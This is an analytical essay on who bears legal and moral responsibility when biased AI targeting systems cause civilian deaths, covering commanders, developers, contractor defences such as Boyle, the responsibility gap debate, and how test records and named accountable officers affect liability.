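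These are good duties for an army to impose, but the legal argument is less convincing. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI has no intent, so a court would have to convict a commander of failing to prevent a crime that no one had committed. They present this as judges adapting existing law, but it seems closer to a new offence of negligently deploying a dangerous system, which states would have to create.

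Proving what a commander should have known is also hard. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues that knowing a system's documented capabilities does not mean a commander should have known what it would do in a particular attack. A fast system may cause harm without warning.

Bias can make this part of the case easier to prove because the same errors recur. Suppose troops report that 30 of the first 100 "fighters" a system flagged in one district were migrant workers with prepaid phones. After that report, the commander can't plausibly call the next such error unforeseeable. Scharf and Bazzy note that commanders also have a duty to seek information that is reasonably available to them, so one who never asked who the flagged people turned out to be would have a weak excuse.

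### Developers and weapons reviewers

A developer who deliberately designed a weapon to attack an ethnic group could be criminally liable for taking part in the resulting crimes. Scharf and Bazzy give the example of a developer who trains a model mainly on images of people of colour because he believes they are more likely to be terrorists. Scharf and Bazzy would treat developers, testers and procurement officers as de facto commanders of the system. But a commander must be able to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, and an engineer at a software company has no such power over soldiers.

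Accessory liability, which covers people who help others commit crimes, fits developers better. Scharf and Bazzy would use it against people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, however, someone who aids a crime is generally liable only if they acted for the purpose of making the crime easier to commit. An engineer who carelessly failed to collect pictures of wheelchair users did not have that purpose.

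Some scholars would remove the need to prove a guilty mind and impose strict liability. Scharf and Bazzy discuss an argument of this kind by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake, who build on a doctrine from the Yugoslavia tribunal. The doctrine made people who joined a common criminal plan liable for other members' further crimes. Scharf and Bazzy object that even this doctrine required the crimes to be foreseeable, that the Rome Statute doesn't include it, and that the tribunal for Cambodia refused to apply it. Their objection is sound, and convicting an engineer of a war crime without personal fault would also be hard to defend morally.

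Causation is also hard to prove. Bo notes that years and great distances may separate a developer's work from an attack, so a court would have to decide what the developer could have foreseen. With bias, causation may also be a matter of probability. Suppose a counter misses 10% of wheelchair users, while a version trained on better data would have missed 2%. The better version would have detected about eight of every ten users the counter missed, so the probability that poor data caused any particular miss is about 80%. That might satisfy a civil court, which usually requires only more than 50%, but not a criminal court, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the better version would have missed 6%, the probability falls to 40%, and a civil claim would probably fail too.

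Investigators could get closer to an answer by running both versions on the footage from the attack. They can do this only if someone kept the footage and the exact software version. Scharf and Bazzy warn that if a system has changed since the attack, experts may be unable to reconstruct how it worked at the time.

People who review weapons might also be liable. Bo cites the legal scholar Paola Gaeta's suggestion that they could be criminally responsible if they seriously fail to determine whether a new weapon is illegal. This depends on reading Article 36, which imposes its duty on states, as also binding individual reviewers.

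### The supplying company

The ICC can try only people, so a company can't be a defendant there. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) points to a mismatch between this focus on individuals and modern targeting, where privately designed systems influence decisions long before an officer makes the final one. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty that makes the companies liable. He notes that the experts' text before November's review conference gave companies no responsibility.

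Victims can try to sue a supplier for damages in a national court, but US law gives military contractors strong defences. The main one comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash because he couldn't get out through the escape hatch. The Court held that a supplier isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

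- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

The supplier would have a good case for this defence if the contract said that the people counter may miss at most 5% of each group, and the counter met that limit in tests. If the contract didn't mention groups, the supplier would struggle to show that the government had approved a precise specification for bias. Courts would also have to decide how this defence applies to a model whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from a drawing that an official could inspect.

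A second defence protects suppliers when the military uses their products in combat. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew mistook it for a fighter jet, killing 290 people. Families sued the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case, partly because US law bars claims against the government over combatant activities in wartime. The court held that the families couldn't avoid that rule by suing the manufacturers instead. The protection is less certain when a contractor broke the military's instructions, an issue that reached the Supreme Court in *Hencely v. Fluor*.

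A supplier can therefore contribute to a fatal misidentification and owe the victims nothing. The usual justification is that companies would otherwise refuse to supply the government or charge it for the risk, and that judges would end up second-guessing decisions in battle. That is a reasonable argument for moving the cost to the state, but it is much weaker if the state doesn't pay the victims either.

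### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this problem its usual name, the "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A learning system's behaviour comes partly from its training, so its designers have less control over it and there is less reason to blame them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) extends the argument to software that AI systems write, review and test without people.

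Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He reasoned that the programmer may have warned the buyer that the weapon could make mistakes, the commander didn't choose the particular target, and the weapon can't suffer punishment. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some of its attacks, and that using such a weapon would be wrong because a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths.

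*Crisis Governance at the Joints* summarises how the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four kinds. In one, nobody is to blame. In two others, nobody can explain what happened, either morally or to the public. In the last, nobody was in a position to prevent the harm. A single remedy is unlikely to deal with all four, because a confession of guilt wouldn't explain a model's output, and even a perfect explanation wouldn't compensate a family for the harm.

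Kevin Jon Heller argues that this gap in responsibility is not new. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank isn't guilty of a war crime either, so in his view autonomous weapons matter only if they widen such gaps. He expects them to make fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Bo agrees that a gap already exists but doesn't think we should accept it as inevitable. She argues that many so-called mistakes come from failures spread across a system of people and software. Hathaway and Khan similarly propose making recklessness a basis for legal responsibility in *“Mistakes” in War* (2024). Bo also doubts that anyone can compare the error rates of people and machines when armies publish so little about human errors.

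Another reply to Matthias is that responsibility stays with whoever deploys the weapon. A commander who releases a system that he can't predict has still chosen to release it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, make a related point about civil law, where a defendant needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. A system's unpredictability is therefore part of the foreseeable risk and doesn't excuse the defendant. This is a good answer on compensation, but foreseeing a risk doesn't prove intent in a criminal court.

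Responsibility can also be shared. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that in some cases the person who deploys a system and the company that provides it are each fully answerable for the harm. This prevents either from avoiding responsibility by blaming the other. However, being answerable here means having a duty to give an account of the harm, which is different from being guilty or owing a debt.

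The responsibility gap is narrower for bias than for many other failures. A team can measure how often a detector overlooks wheelchair users before anyone relies on it, so the harm isn't unpredictable in the sense Matthias meant. There is hardly a philosophical gap for an outdated record like the Minab entry, since nothing about it was beyond human understanding or control. The difficulty is establishing who failed to correct it and making a government that knows the answer disclose it.

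### How tests and records change liability

Design measures rarely create a new legal duty, but they change what people can prove. Suppose the supplier reports to the ministry that the people counter missed 7 of 35 partly hidden wheelchair and crutch users in its test. An official files the report and tells the commander only that the software passed. The army then attacks a building where the counter has overlooked several people in wheelchairs, and they die.

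Without the report, everyone could say that the failure was a surprise. The report lets the supplier show that it gave the warning required for the *Boyle* defence. The ministry knew of the danger, so the state would find it hard to argue that it took every feasible precaution. The official may have been derelict in his duty. The commander has some evidence that he didn't know, though an investigator should ask why he never requested the results for each group. If he had read the report and relied on the count anyway, a prosecutor would have some basis for a recklessness case.

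Good records can also protect a careful team by showing that it tested the software on each group, set limits in advance and restricted its use to places where it worked. Logs also help investigators, especially if they preserve what the operator could see at the time, as *Crisis Governance at the Joints* suggests. According to the Asser Institute's analysis, platforms like Maven let planners choose which datasets to use and can flag old data. Records of those settings would show whether someone had switched off a safeguard, which could itself breach the duty of precautions.

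The same records can discourage testing. Suppose one army tests its detector and learns that it misses 20% of a group, while another army runs no test. If liability depends only on actual knowledge, the second army's officers face less legal risk, even though its civilians are no safer. The *Boyle* defence has a similar weakness, since a supplier must warn of dangers it knows about and so may be better off not looking for them. A "should have known" standard reduces this incentive, because an army can't escape liability by skipping an easy check. Governments can reduce it further by requiring tests for each group and treating a missing test as evidence of negligence.

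A treaty could also make design evidence part of a state's defence. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) offers model wording for cyber weapons under which a state would be responsible for harm caused by an autonomous system it had authorised, even if no person took part in the targeting decision. To escape responsibility, the state would have to prove both that the system exceeded a required score for human control and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits.

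A similar rule for physical weapons would deal with bias quite well. A biased detector usually makes its mistakes while working within its programmed limits, so the state couldn't use a good score to avoid paying. The score could still mislead if the same ministry chose the measure, ran the test and kept the results secret.

Records can also hide careless reviews, because an army can produce a signed form for every target even if reviewers spent 20 seconds on each. Investigators should therefore look for records that are hard to fake through routine sign-off, such as how long reviewers spent, which images they opened and how often they rejected a recommendation. A log with 1,000 approvals and no rejections would be better evidence of rubber-stamping than of careful review.

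### Putting names on decisions

Organisations can also assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Blycha and colleagues report that Australian defence policy already requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each AI function. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a named person for every major decision about the most advanced AI, such as releasing a model or letting AI agents run. Before acting, a company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. It would later add what happened.

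A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. Only the supervisor would know who had raised objections, so that junior staff could object without being penalised. The existence of a record would always be public, even if its contents were secret. The aim is to prevent committees from obscuring who made a decision, without making one person answer for a whole institution's failure.

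An army could adapt this record for its target database. For the building in Minab, it would have shown who last confirmed the entry and on what evidence. It would also have listed the analyst who flagged the change in 2019 as a challenger, and a named person would have had to answer the objection. But holding a named officer responsible is fair only if the job comes with real power. An officer who must sign for 1,000 targets a day but can't delay any of them would still take the blame for decisions they couldn't control.

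It is harder to show that named roles prevent harm. One method is a counterfactual review, in which researchers examine past failures and judge whether a named person with the power to object would have prevented each one. If they reviewed eight cases and answered yes in all of them, the true share of preventable failures could still be as low as 69%, at 95% confidence (0.69⁸ is about 0.05), even if the cases were a random sample and every judgement were right.

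Researchers tend to choose famous or well-documented failures, and they already know which warning mattered. Reviewing only failures also leaves out cases where a named officer signed without looking, or where an extra objection would have delayed a sound decision. Researchers can use such a review to find decisions nobody was clearly responsible for and to suggest which roles to create, but not to measure how many errors those roles would prevent.

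An exercise would provide better evidence. An army could randomly select half of its targeting teams to have a named person responsible for each target, plant the same false entries in every team's list, and compare how many each group catches and how long the work takes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends checking what each accountable person can actually stop or change, but acknowledges that it has no strong evidence for the practice and that there is little research on accountability for AI agents.

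### When legal compliance becomes the goal

Elke Schwarz argues in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026) that work on "responsible AI" concentrates on meeting legal requirements, although what is lawful isn't always ethical. She would rather ask whether current choices are likely to lead to "a more violent future". She sees responsibility as a relationship between people, in which those subjected to force count as human beings and not as data points.

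A focus on compliance could make violence easier in several ways. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes a "moral buffer" that weakens people's sense of responsibility when a machine stands between them and a death. A certificate that the machine is lawful could weaken that sense further. Scharf and Bazzy warn that insisting on human oversight where it doesn't work may distract from alternatives, including bans on some weapons. Legal approval, like a bias correction, can also increase total harm by encouraging wider use.

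Schwarz's criticism is a good reason not to treat a passed test as moral permission, but the tests are still worth keeping, because a commander without them would still attack and would know less about whom the software overlooks. To respond to her question, a government could require the person who approves a system to estimate in writing how many more attacks it will make possible and how many civilians are likely to die in them. That person would then have to defend the expected number of deaths as well as the error rate.
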